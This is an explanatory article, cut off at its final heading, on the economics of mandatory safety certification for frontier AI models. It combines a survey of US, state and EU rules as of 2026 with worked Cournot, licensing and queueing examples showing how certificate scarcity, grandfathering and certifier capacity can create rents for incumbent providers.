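# When safety certification creates scarcity rents for incumbent AI providers

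## What safety certification means and who certifies AI models in 2026

Safety certification is a finding by an authorised body that a product, or the company behind it, meets a stated safety standard. Aircraft and medicines have long needed similar approval, and governments are now deciding whether the most capable AI models should too. The main argument for requiring it is external harm, meaning damage to people who neither buy nor sell the product, such as patients whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted break-in.

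Certification also affects who can compete. Suppose a government forbids the sale of any frontier model (a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones available) until a public laboratory has tested it. Three companies have approval. A fourth applies but must wait nine months because the laboratory has enough staff for only a few assessments a year. The legislature then asks the three approved companies whether they would pay a levy to hire more testers. The levy would shorten the wait for their own next models, but it would also let the fourth company enter the market sooner and take some of their customers. Whether the levy would benefit them financially depends on how long the queue is, how often they release new models and how much business they would lose to the fourth company.

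### Certificates, licences and rents

A certificate is a finding of fact, while a licence is legal permission that a company needs to sell a product or carry out an activity. A certificate acts as a licence only where a law makes it a condition of sale, as in the example. A voluntary certificate can still be worth money because a bank or an insurer may insist on one, but a company without one can still sell to everyone else.

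A certifier is the public or private body that tests applicants and issues certificates. Certifiers themselves need approval, called accreditation, and whoever controls accreditation decides how many certifiers there are. Certification capacity is the number of assessments that all certifiers together can complete in a given time. Capacity is separate from the standard, so the legislature in the example could double the number of testers without changing the test's difficulty.

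The three approved companies are incumbents and the fourth is an entrant. Suppose each incumbent earns $5 billion a year while the entrant waits, and would earn $4 billion once it arrived. If the entrant's model meets the standard, the extra $1 billion is a scarcity rent, meaning profit that exists only because the number of permitted sellers is limited. If the model is dangerous and would fail the test, the extra profit is a return the incumbents have earned by being safer. Scarcity rent is therefore whatever profit would vanish if the certifier issued a certificate tomorrow to every applicant that deserves one. In practice, nobody can observe the split until the entrant's model has been assessed.

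Taxi permits are a familiar example of scarcity rents. New York City limits the number of yellow cabs by requiring each to carry a permit called a medallion, and by 2014 a medallion sold for more than $1 million. The price had little to do with safe driving, since a careful driver without a medallion earned nothing from street hails. Then ride-hailing companies brought in thousands of cars that needed no medallion, and within about four years medallions were selling for less than $200,000. The price fell because these cars ended the scarcity, even though the cabs and their drivers were no worse than before. The AI equivalent of these cars is competing models that reach users without a certificate.

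Economists use the term rent seeking for a company's efforts to win or keep this kind of profit through government instead of through a better product. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly to their benefit. He ranked control over the entry of rivals high among the things an industry wants from the state, along with subsidies, price-fixing and measures against substitute products. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not admitted any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. A few companies organise to get such a restriction because each gains a great deal from it, while the millions of customers who each lose a little have too little at stake to organise against it.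 Stigler also tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks in the early 1930s. He found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where railways had longer hauls, and so less to fear from road competition.

This result is called regulatory capture, in which a regulator or rule serves the regulated companies instead of the public. Stigler's theory is a good guide to who will lobby for a barrier, but it helps little in judging whether the barrier is justified, because a rule can enrich incumbents and still prevent real harm.

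### Who certifies AI models as of December 2026

No American or EU law makes the sale of a frontier model as such depend on a safety certificate. The United States has a voluntary federal review, while some states have passed laws on disclosure and on outside auditors. The EU has a genuine certification system, but it was built for particular uses of AI and not for general-purpose models. (China is stricter. Since August 2023 providers of many public-facing generative AI services there have had to pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator.)

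| Rule | Binding on AI developers? | Covers frontier models? | Outside approval before sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal review, Executive Order 14409 | No | Yes, but reportedly not open-weight ones | No |
| California SB 53 (disclosure) | Yes | Yes | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (approval of auditors) | No; AB 1405 binds auditors | Yes, along with other AI | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (yearly outside audit) | Yes, from 2028, for large developers | Yes | No |
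| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, once the duties apply | Only as part of a high-risk system | For some systems |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | No |

**The federal review.** President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 directs several agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyberattack and cyberdefence capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", outside organisations that get early access to strengthen their defences. The public release may come later still. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the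 section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

Before the order was signed, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, had suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). A May draft had a 90-day window, but Trump withdrew it hours before the signing ceremony because he was concerned that it would slow American companies in their race with China. The signed version cut the window to 30 days and added the clause against licensing. Just Security calls the lack of a mandate the order's main flaw, arguing that a voluntary regime cannot bind developers who don't want to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a related concern that coverage could have gaps if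 major developers decline to take part or if the agencies draw the criteria narrowly.

Most large developers will probably take part anyway. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren expects the leading laboratories to cooperate "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". Vinh Nguyen, writing in the same piece, is more concerned with capacity. Too narrow a definition of a covered model would let developers release dangerous capabilities without evaluation, while too broad a definition would use up the few people able to do the reviews. That shortage could create a queue like the one in the opening example, although the order leaves developers legally free to release a model without waiting.

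The agencies finished the framework for carrying out the order by the 1 August deadline, but the White House declined to disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), three people familiar with the policy say it is aimed at the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and exempts open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was already calling the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The government had restricted individual model releases during the summer, which helps explain the label.

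Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House previewed the framework to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right wrote to ask for its publication. Companies that know roughly where the threshold lies can plan their training and release dates around it instead of guessing. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls, where the government has for decades published plain thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy also notes that roughly 100 organisations have early access to reviewed models, with no published criteria for joining them.

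This looks like Stigler's pattern, but the evidence for capture is thin. It shows that large companies saw the rules first, not that they wrote them. Open-weight developers are exempt, so they lose little by not seeing the rules and may even gain if the review slows their closed rivals. A small developer of closed models has the most to lose if it is approaching the threshold without knowing where it is.

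**State laws on private verifiers.** California has gone furthest in setting up an accreditation system. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a state approves to assess AI developers or models. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page sets no cap on the number of IVOs, so capacity will depend on how demanding the criteria are. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also convene working groups on the standards and criteria that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Incumbents will thus take part in work on the criteria for becoming a certifier. The statute mentions start-ups only in a list of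 parties that the agency consults "as appropriate".

SB 813 expressly allows companies to develop and deploy AI in California without hiring an IVO, and designation of an IVO is not a state endorsement of any model. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have had the Attorney General approve private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Those bodies would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from models that fell short. A later draft had a state standards commission instead. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, welcomed the 24 August amendments that removed the commission and clarified that audits were optional, but it still considered a California-only framework premature.

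The companion law, AB 1405, does create a licence, but only auditors need it. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, from 1 January 2029 no one may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit unless they are registered. A covered audit checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the two California laws as setting up a state licensing process for IVOs. That description fits the registration rule for auditors, but it could mislead readers into thinking that AI developers need a licence.

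Illinois instead puts the duty on developers. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026, requires a yearly independent audit of large frontier developers. According to Latham & Watkins, the revenue threshold is $500 million and the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028. DLA Piper (2026) described it that month as the only AI law in the United States that requires a third-party audit. Because the audit is yearly and applies to the developer, no individual model has to wait for it. The revenue threshold also eases the usual worry about barriers to entry, since start-ups below it avoid a cost that their larger rivals must pay.

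Two further schemes are under consideration. Virginia's legislature has ordered a study of whether to develop a framework for IVOs (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026). DLA Piper reports that a bipartisan pair of legislators in Congress has circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, under which the federal government would license IVOs and large frontier developers would have to retain them. This is the American design closest to the opening example, because the number of licensed verifiers would limit how fast developers could meet a legal duty. However, the duty would be to undergo an audit, which is less restrictive than a ban on selling without one.

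California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a disclosure law, though people sometimes count it among the certification laws. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced it on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. According to StateScoop's summary, developers of frontier models must publish their safety frameworks, report major incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Each developer writes its own framework, and nobody approves it in advance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the logic as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Disclosure takes staff time, which burdens a small company more than a large one, but it creates no queue and no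 fixed number of places, so any protection SB 53 gives incumbents does not come from a shortage of certificates.

**The EU AI Act**, in force since August 2024, is the only regime in this group under which a company can need a certifier's approval before it may sell. It requires a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants or serve as a safety component of a medical device. For most of the uses listed in the Act, the provider carries out the check itself. An outside certifier, which EU law calls a notified body, is required for some biometric systems and for products that already needed one, such as many medical devices. National authorities designate the notified bodies, so accreditation and capacity matter here. The Act as adopted set start dates of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August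 2027 for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest.

General-purpose models fall under a separate chapter of the Act. Its duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers must document their models. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers don't need a notified body for any of this, and they receive no certificate. A European certifier becomes involved only when somebody builds a frontier model into a product or system that requires certification, and the maker of that product or system is usually the one who has to wait for it.

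## How a limit on certificates becomes profit

Suppose all companies sell the same AI service, and buyers will take a total quantity Q at a price of 100 − Q. Each unit costs 10 to supply, and only the n companies with a certificate may sell it. Each year, these companies choose how much to supply without knowing the others' choices, and the price settles where buyers take everything on offer. Economists call this Cournot competition. It suits a business in which companies must commit to data-centre capacity before they know what price it will bring. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a version of it for businesses that build competing products on the same AI model.

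Suppose a company's rivals together supply Y units. If the company supplies q, the price is 100 − Y − q and its profit is (90 − Y − q) × q, which is highest when q = (90 − Y)/2. When all n companies follow this rule, each supplies 90/(n + 1) units and earns a margin of 90/(n + 1) per unit, so its yearly profit is (90/(n + 1))².

| Certified companies | Price | Total output | Yearly profit of each | Yearly loss to each from one more certificate |
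|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 45 | 2,025 | 1,125 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 900 | 393.75 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 67.5 | 506.25 | 182.25 |
| 4 | 28 | 72 | 324 | 99 |
| 5 | 25 | 75 | 225 | 59.69 |

Three certified companies each earn 506.25 a year. A fourth certificate lowers the price from 32.5 to 28 and each company's profit to 324, so each incumbent loses 182.25 a year. At an interest rate of 10 percent, a permanent loss of 182.25 a year has a present value of 1,822.5. If the fourth company's model meets the safety standard, the 182.25 is scarcity rent. Each incumbent would still earn the other 324 after the fourth certificate, because few companies can build such a model.

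Each holder's loss from one more certificate shrinks quickly as the number of certificates grows. A company with the only certificate would lose 1,125 a year from a second one, while each of four holders would lose only 99 from a fifth. Holders should therefore oppose new certificates most strongly when there are very few, and each one issued gives them less reason to oppose the next.

### Who would pay to keep the fourth company out

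Suppose lobbying decides whether the fourth company gets its certificate, and each side will spend up to the amount it would gain or lose. The entrant would gain 324 a year. Each incumbent would lose 182.25, so the entrant would outspend any one of them. Two incumbents together would lose 364.5 and all three would lose 546.75, so either group would outspend the entrant if its members pooled their money.

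However, each incumbent would be protected whether or not it contributed, so it would rather the other two paid. A trade association with compulsory dues solves that problem, and a joint standards body in which the incumbents already meet might too. In this example, only a monopolist would outbid a newcomer on its own, because it would lose 1,125 from the newcomer's entry and the newcomer would gain 900. A joint position from all the certificate holders is therefore a better warning sign than a complaint from one of them.

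Buyers also benefit from entry. The lower price raises their consumer surplus, the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they do pay, by 313.875, from 2,278.125 to 2,592. Buyers and the entrant together gain 637.875 while the incumbents lose 546.75, so total surplus rises by 91.125 a year. But the buyers' gain is spread thinly among them, which is the imbalance Stigler described.

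The figure of 91.125 leaves out harm to outsiders. If the fourth company's model would cause more than 91.125 of expected harm to them each year, society is better off without it, regardless of the incumbents' motives for saying so.

It also leaves out the cost of the assessment. Suppose testing the fourth company's models takes experts' time and computing worth 200 a year. The entrant would pay this, because it would still make 124. Society would lose, because the entry is worth only 91.125 before that cost. The entrant gains more than society does because most of its profit is taken from the incumbents, an effect economists call business stealing. So even when every applicant is safe, one more certificate can cost society more than it is worth.

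### Why a queue pays better than a costly rule

A demanding rule that applies to every company can keep a rival out and still leave the incumbents worse off. Suppose complying costs each company 330 a year, however much it sells. The fourth company would earn only 324 before that cost, so it stays out. Each incumbent also pays the 330, which leaves it with 506.25 − 330 = 176.25, less than the 324 it would earn if there were no such rule and the rival entered.

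Grandfathering, which exempts existing holders from the new requirement, changes the result. The newcomer still faces a cost of 330 and stays out, while the incumbents pay nothing and keep the full 506.25. A queue for assessments protects incumbents equally well while it lasts. A nine-month wait, as in the opening example, would be worth about 137 to each incumbent.

| Situation | What the fourth company does | Yearly profit of each incumbent |
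|---|---|---|
| Fourth certificate, no new cost | Enters and earns 324 | 324 |
| Cost of 330 for everyone | Stays out | 176.25 |
| Cost of 330 for newcomers only | Stays out | 506.25 |
| Queue | Waits | 506.25 until the wait ends |

A rule's strictness therefore matters less to incumbents than whom it binds. Tsoy reaches a compatible result in a model of the AI supply chain, where minimum safety levels raise safety spending, but strict ones reduce everyone's profits and might drive the provider of the underlying AI model out of the market.

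Salop and Scheffman (1983) set out the general theory in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. They compared the tactic with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive out a rival and hopes to recover the money later. Raising a rival's costs is profitable at once, doesn't require large reserves, and works even if the rival stays in the market. Suppose a testing rule adds 10 to the fourth company's cost per unit and nothing to anyone else's. The company still enters, but it sells 10 units instead of 18, and each incumbent earns 400 instead of 324. Salop and Scheffman's own example is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator".

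They also give a test, under which the tactic is profitable if it raises the price that the dominant company can get for its existing output by more than it raises that company's average cost. The rule that costs each company 330 fails this test by a wide margin. Keeping the fourth company out raises the price by only 4.5, from 28 to 32.5, while 330 spread over the 22.5 units that each incumbent then sells adds about 14.7 to the cost of each unit.

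That verdict depends on the companies having had no fixed costs beforehand. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that in many models of competition between a few companies, a company can profit from a higher fixed cost even when it pays the full amount itself. Suppose each company already spends 200 a year on training models, however much it sells. With four companies in the market, each makes a profit of 124. A new rule that costs each company 130 a year raises its fixed costs to 330 and makes the market unprofitable for a fourth company. The remaining three then make 176.25 each, which is 52.25 more than before, even after paying for the rule. With these numbers, a rule just costly enough to keep out the fourth company raises the incumbents' profits if their existing fixed costs exceed about 142 a year.

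This case probably resembles frontier AI more closely than the one without fixed costs. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the high cost of training a model and the very low cost of serving each additional user push the market towards natural monopoly. If they are right about the costs, a company that backs an expensive rule may profit from it even when the rule doesn't exempt incumbents. Hviid and Olczak therefore warn regulators to be careful when companies appear to argue against their own interests.

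The incumbents won't agree on how far to raise fixed costs, though. If fixed costs reached 900 a year, there would be room for only one company, and it would make a profit of 1,125. A company sure of being the survivor would want that, but the other two incumbents would not, so a trade association is likely to stop at a cost that all its members can bear.

Rules can also favour newcomers. If a requirement added 10 to the three incumbents' unit costs and exempted the fourth company, that newcomer would earn 576 instead of 324. Illinois's revenue threshold for audits mildly favours newcomers in a similar way. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024) analyses a market in which dominant companies face closer scrutiny, and finds that this lowers the barrier to entry but also causes a race to the bottom on safety, because smaller companies can commit more violations without losing their reputation. An exemption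 for small companies therefore needs a limit based on what their models can do, so that it doesn't cover dangerous models.

### What uncertified models do to the rent

So far buyers could buy only from certified companies. Now suppose they can get an equally good uncertified model, perhaps a downloadable or foreign one, for 25. Certified companies then can't charge more than 25. At that price buyers take 75 units, and the certified companies supply all of them if buyers prefer a certified model when prices are equal. Three companies would sell 25 units each at a margin of 15 and earn 375 each. Four would sell 18.75 units each and earn 281.25 each. The fourth certificate now costs each incumbent 93.75, about half as much as before.

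With a fourth certificate, the three incumbents together lose 281.25, exactly what the entrant gains, so their joint lobby can no longer outspend the entrant. The entrant takes a share of the sales without lowering the price, because the uncertified model has already lowered it. Buyers therefore gain nothing from the fourth certificate, and the entrant loses them as natural allies.

If the government banned the uncertified model, each of the three incumbents would earn 506.25 again, a gain of 131.25. Blocking the fourth certificate would save each of them only 93.75. Companies with certificates therefore have a stronger financial incentive to restrict downloadable and foreign models than to block the next applicant. Their arguments for restricting such models may still be sound, since nobody has tested an uncertified model against the standard.

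How much this matters depends on whether buyers regard the uncertified models as equivalent. Open-weight models are the obvious test case. They cost 90 percent less than closed models of the same measured intelligence, according to Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. Yet Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models kept about 80 percent of usage at an average of six times the price. Closed models would have lost nearly all their customers if buyers saw no other difference. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which AI companies measure usage), likewise concluded that even drastic differences in cost don't fully shift demand and that closed providers keep their pricing power for critical work.

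The 25 in the example is therefore best read as the price of an open model plus the extra a buyer would pay for a closed one. On this evidence the extra is large, and open models limit the rent much less than their prices suggest. All three studies use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between models by changing a line of code. Nagle and Yue estimate that their data cover just under 1 percent of the market. Large companies with negotiated contracts probably find switching harder, so open models may restrain prices even less in the rest of the market.

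### Why later owners defend a limit that never enriched them

A company that earns 506.25 every year is worth 5,062.5 at an interest rate of 10 percent. Economists call this sum the company's franchise value if it would lose all of that profit along with its licence. An investor who buys the company at that price earns 10 percent, as on any other investment, because the profit from the limit on certificates has gone to whoever owned the company when the limit took effect. If the government then issues a fourth certificate, the company's value falls to 3,240 and the new owner loses 1,822.5, or 36 percent of the purchase price. The new owner therefore has a strong reason to defend the limit, despite having gained nothing from it.

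In *The Transitional Gains Trap*, Tullock (1975) asked why many government programmes that seem designed to help an industry leave the people in it no better off than anyone else. He argued that the first beneficiaries had taken the whole gain, and later ones had paid full price for their place. Ending such a programme would still inflict large losses on the current holders, so it survives.

In the market for New York's taxi medallions, those losses fell on recent buyers. The city sold medallions for $10 each in 1937, according to Rosenthal (2019), who investigated the trade for *The New York Times*. About 4,000 drivers bought them between 2002 and 2014, as the price climbed from $200,000 to its peak, and many borrowed heavily. After the crash these drivers still owed their debts, while earlier owners who had sold near the peak kept the proceeds. By the end of 2024 a city programme had helped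 2,042 owners obtain $473 million of debt forgiveness, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Office of Financial Stability Annual Report 2024*.

Medallion prices exaggerate the rent, however. Rosenthal found that reckless lending and deliberate overpayment by some fleet owners had inflated a bubble, and that drivers' incomes barely changed while prices soared. Part of the buyers' losses therefore came from the collapse of the bubble rather than from lost rent.

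The winners from a fourth certificate would gain 637.875 a year and the incumbents would lose 546.75, so in principle the winners could compensate the incumbents. Munger (2018), in *Tullock and the welfare costs of corruption*, explains why such bargains seldom happen. Once the holders give up their privilege, they have no leverage to enforce a promise of future payments, so they have little reason to believe one. Munger is writing mainly about corrupt officials, but shareholders would face the same difficulty.

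Tullock treated the creation of such gains as a mistake by lawmakers. Holcombe (2019), in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, argues that politicians may create them on purpose, to extract something from the people who want the privilege. If so, a shortage of certifiers could persist because it benefits the officials who could end it.

An early advantage can fade before it becomes a trap. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, gives the example of the first graduates of South Carolina's state university, whose degrees were valuable because so few people had one. The university kept admitting students, and the premium disappeared. Had it closed, the existing graduates would eventually have gained as their number fell. The first AI certificates would also lose their premium if certifiers stayed open to every qualified applicant. If certificates stay scarce for years, they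 will become more like medallions, because investors will have paid for the shortage. Capacity is therefore easiest to add at the start.

### How the real AI market differs from the example

AI models differ, and Tsoy's version of Cournot competition allows for this with a number that measures how closely products substitute for one another. Suppose a unit sold by a rival lowers a company's price only half as much as a unit of its own. With the same costs as before, three companies would earn 900 each, and a fourth would reduce that to about 661. Each incumbent would lose 27 percent of its profit, compared with 36 percent in the basic example. Together the incumbents would lose 716 while the entrant gained 661, so a joint lobby would have only slightly more at stake than the entrant. Total surplus would rise by about 551 instead of 91, mainly because buyers value the extra variety. If AI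 models suit different uses, the basic example makes exclusion look more attractive to incumbents and less harmful to society than it would be.

Innovation may limit how long a certificate stays valuable. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) tracked weekly sales of individual model versions on OpenRouter. A frontier version's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96 percent in a year. Newer versions from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. Actual revenue fell less because the market was growing fast. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' own revenue, the drop would have been between 67 and 78 percent.

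The present value of 1,822.5 assumes that the rent lasts forever. If a certificate instead covers a single version and the rent declines as fast as revenue does in that 67 to 78 percent range, the present value falls to about 110 to 150. The incumbent also has to rejoin the queue with its next version. A certificate that covers the whole company and all its future models would be far more valuable, and companies would have far more reason to fight over who gets one.

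Rapid innovation also makes delay worse for buyers. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the price of a given quality of AI service falls by about 70 percent a year through the release of new models, since developers seldom cut the price of old ones. In the example, keeping out the fourth company only holds the price at 32.5 instead of 28. In the real market, a queue that held up every new model would interrupt the main process by which AI gets cheaper. Zhang and colleagues also find that the business a new model takes from its rivals is worth only about three quarters of the benefit buyers receive beyond what they pay, whereas in the Cournot example the incumbents' loss is 1.7 times the buyers' gain. The earlier worry about wasteful entry is therefore weaker for AI than the example implies.

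Falling costs can also enlarge the rent. If the cost of supplying a unit fell from 10 to 5 while the number of certificates stayed at three, a fourth certificate would reduce each incumbent's annual profit by 203 instead of 182.25. The certificate holders keep part of the savings that competition would have passed on to buyers.

The number of competitors has been growing. In a 2026 policy brief, the OECD counted the developers on what it calls the AI Economic Frontier, those offering the best performance available at a given price. Their number rose from two to eight in three years, and developers typically stayed on the frontier for only a few months. The number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding went from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, and the OECD's price index for language models fell by nearly 80 percent over the same period. A limit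 of two certificates, set when the frontier had two developers, would have held back much of this competition.

In the Cournot example, each company's profit falls from 900 to 100 when the number of companies rises from two to eight, and a ninth certificate would reduce it by only another 19 a year. Incumbents would have little reason to oppose that certificate. But the OECD's frontier includes cheap models of modest ability as well as the most capable ones. A hospital or bank that wants the best model may have only three or four suppliers to choose from, and the example with three incumbents is probably more accurate for those customers.

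The OECD warns that chips, data centres and capital are concentrated in few hands, and expects the resulting risks to competition to grow. This concentration limits the number of frontier developers whether or not anyone requires a certificate. If a fourth company can't obtain enough chips to train a competitive model, a limit of three certificates adds nothing to the incumbents' profits.

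## How entry is held back without a formal cap

The calculations above assume a fixed number of certificates. Few governments would announce a cap on safety certificates, but a regulator can produce the same result through the strictness of the standard, the evidence it demands, the number of certifiers, the waiting time and the terms of renewal. An incumbent can ask for changes to any of these that would slow newcomers, and it will usually have a reasonable safety argument. That argument may be right, so the request alone is not enough to establish the incumbent's motive.

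### The level of the standard

An incumbent could ask for a threshold that its own models already pass and most newcomers' models don't. It would argue that powerful models need the best available safeguards, and that the leading companies have shown what is achievable.

Buyers who can't judge quality pay for the average they expect, and sellers of better products leave if that price doesn't cover their costs. Hayne Leland studied minimum standards as a remedy in *Quacks, Lemons and Licensing* (1979) and found that they make society better off in a number of cases, but that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high.

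A small example loosely based on his model gives both results. Suppose 100 sellers have quality scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each can supply one unit. A seller with a score of q will sell only at a price of q or more, because better sellers have better alternatives. Buyers know only the average score of the units on sale. When y units are on sale, the price at which buyers take them all is twice the average score, minus y.

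Without a standard, this market collapses. At any price p, only sellers with scores below p take part, so p units are for sale, with an average score of p/2. Buyers would pay 2 × p/2 − p, which is zero.

| Minimum score | Sellers | Price | Buyers' gain | Sellers' gain | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No sales | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 2,500 |
| 66.7 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 556 | 1,667 | 2,222 |

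A minimum of 50 gives the largest total gain. The sellers' joint profit is highest at a minimum of 66.7, where the remaining sellers gain 50 each on average instead of 25. But about 17 sellers who qualified under the lower standard would lose their business, so a real profession would be unlikely to agree to the higher one unless it exempted existing members. This is one reason stricter standards and grandfathering tend to appear together.

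Leland's results depend on his assumptions about costs. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, assumed decreasing opportunity costs for suppliers and found that licensing is not always desirable in that case. According to a summary of Leland's model on the Healthcare Economist blog, a profession may also set the standard too low, and voluntary certification would probably work better than licensing. The argument for voluntary certification holds for harm to buyers, who can read a certificate and decide for themselves, but not for external harm, such as harm to hospital patients, who don't choose the hospital's AI model. The example also leaves out external harm, so a standard that looks too high in the table could still be right.

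A standard can also be so high that nobody can meet it yet. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice, and the two highest are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. If a legislature required one of those two before any new release, no company could launch a model, and companies with approved models already on sale would face no new competition.

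### The evidence demanded

Two regulators can apply the same standard but require very different proof. An incumbent could propose that every applicant submit a year of incident records from real use, arguing correctly that laboratory tests miss problems that appear only among millions of users. But a newcomer can't collect such records until it has permission to sell.

Producing the evidence for certification can cost far more than the certifier's fee. In the EU, makers of medium- and high-risk medical devices need a certificate from a certifier called a notified body. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of these rules collected costs for a common type of certificate, which covers a manufacturer's quality management. Manufacturers reported that their most recent certificate cost €882,988 on average, including documentation, clinical data and staff time. Notified bodies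 reported average fees of €48,968. The two figures come from separate surveys, and only 56 companies supplied the larger one, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that lower fees would remove only a small part of the cost.

Much of the cost of producing this evidence is fixed, so incumbents may profit from a heavy requirement even when they must meet it themselves. A regulator can reduce the cost for newcomers by letting them rely on data about similar products. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would relax the conditions for doing this with medical devices. In AI, a company that builds on another company's tested model could reuse the earlier results, but only if the model's owner, which may be a competitor, shares them.

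### The number of certifiers

An incumbent could ask the government to accredit only certifiers with secure facilities, vetted staff and experience testing frontier models. The security argument for these requirements is strong. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026, warns that a body with early access to every frontier lab's models would be among the world's most valuable espionage targets.

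The demand for experience is more suspect. According to the same article, evaluators now get access at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. AI companies therefore decide which evaluators gain experience. If accreditation depended on that experience, these companies would have a large say in who could become a certifier, without any formal power over the choice.

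A government that wants more certifiers may also have to wait for them. The European Commission found that approving a notified body under the new medical-device rules took 1,041 days on average, although the most recent case took 745. The total number of bodies can also overstate capacity, because each is approved only for certain types of device, and fewer cover highly complex ones such as active implants. Similarly, an AI certifier that can test a model's cyberattack skills may be unable to test whether it can help with biological weapons, so a country with ten certifiers could still have only one for the most important test.

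The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models the voluntary American review covers. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory act as outside assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. This would provide a check on the agencies' technical judgment. But the paper concedes that an extra assessor takes time, so the proposal would shorten a queue only if the research centres took over work from the agencies instead of adding a stage.

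### The queue

The simplest waiting-line formula gives the average time that an application spends with the certifier, including the review itself:

average stay = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Suppose applications arrive at random, reviews vary randomly in length, and a single team takes them in order. The team can complete 10 reviews a month and receives 8 submissions, 6 from incumbents and 2 from newcomers. The average time from submission to completed review is 1/(10 − 8), or half a month. If incumbents release models more often and submit 7.5 a month, total submissions rise to 9.5 and the average time becomes 1/(10 − 9.5), or two months. A 19 percent increase in submissions, all of it from incumbents, makes the process take four times as long for newcomers.

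The effect is so large because a review team can't save up its idle days. When it is nearly always busy, it has little spare time to clear the backlog from a week with many submissions. Above 10 submissions a month, the queue keeps growing.

This can happen without incumbents intending it. If they flooded the certifier on purpose, their own models would wait two months as well. They could lengthen the queue with less delay to themselves by asking for longer reviews, on the grounds that dangerous models should not be examined in a hurry. If every review took 10 percent longer, capacity would fall from 10 reviews a month to about 9.1. With 8 submissions a month, the average time at the certifier would rise from 0.5 to 0.92 months.

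Small additions to capacity have an equally large effect. At 9.5 submissions a month, one more review a month cuts the average stay from two months to 20 days. The levy in the opening example is therefore cheap for what it achieves, but an incumbent could also preserve a long queue by blocking a modest budget increase.

Real submissions don't arrive at random. The queue will be longer than the formula predicts if AI companies time their releases to answer one another's, and shorter if they book their reviews months ahead.

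### When the certificate runs out

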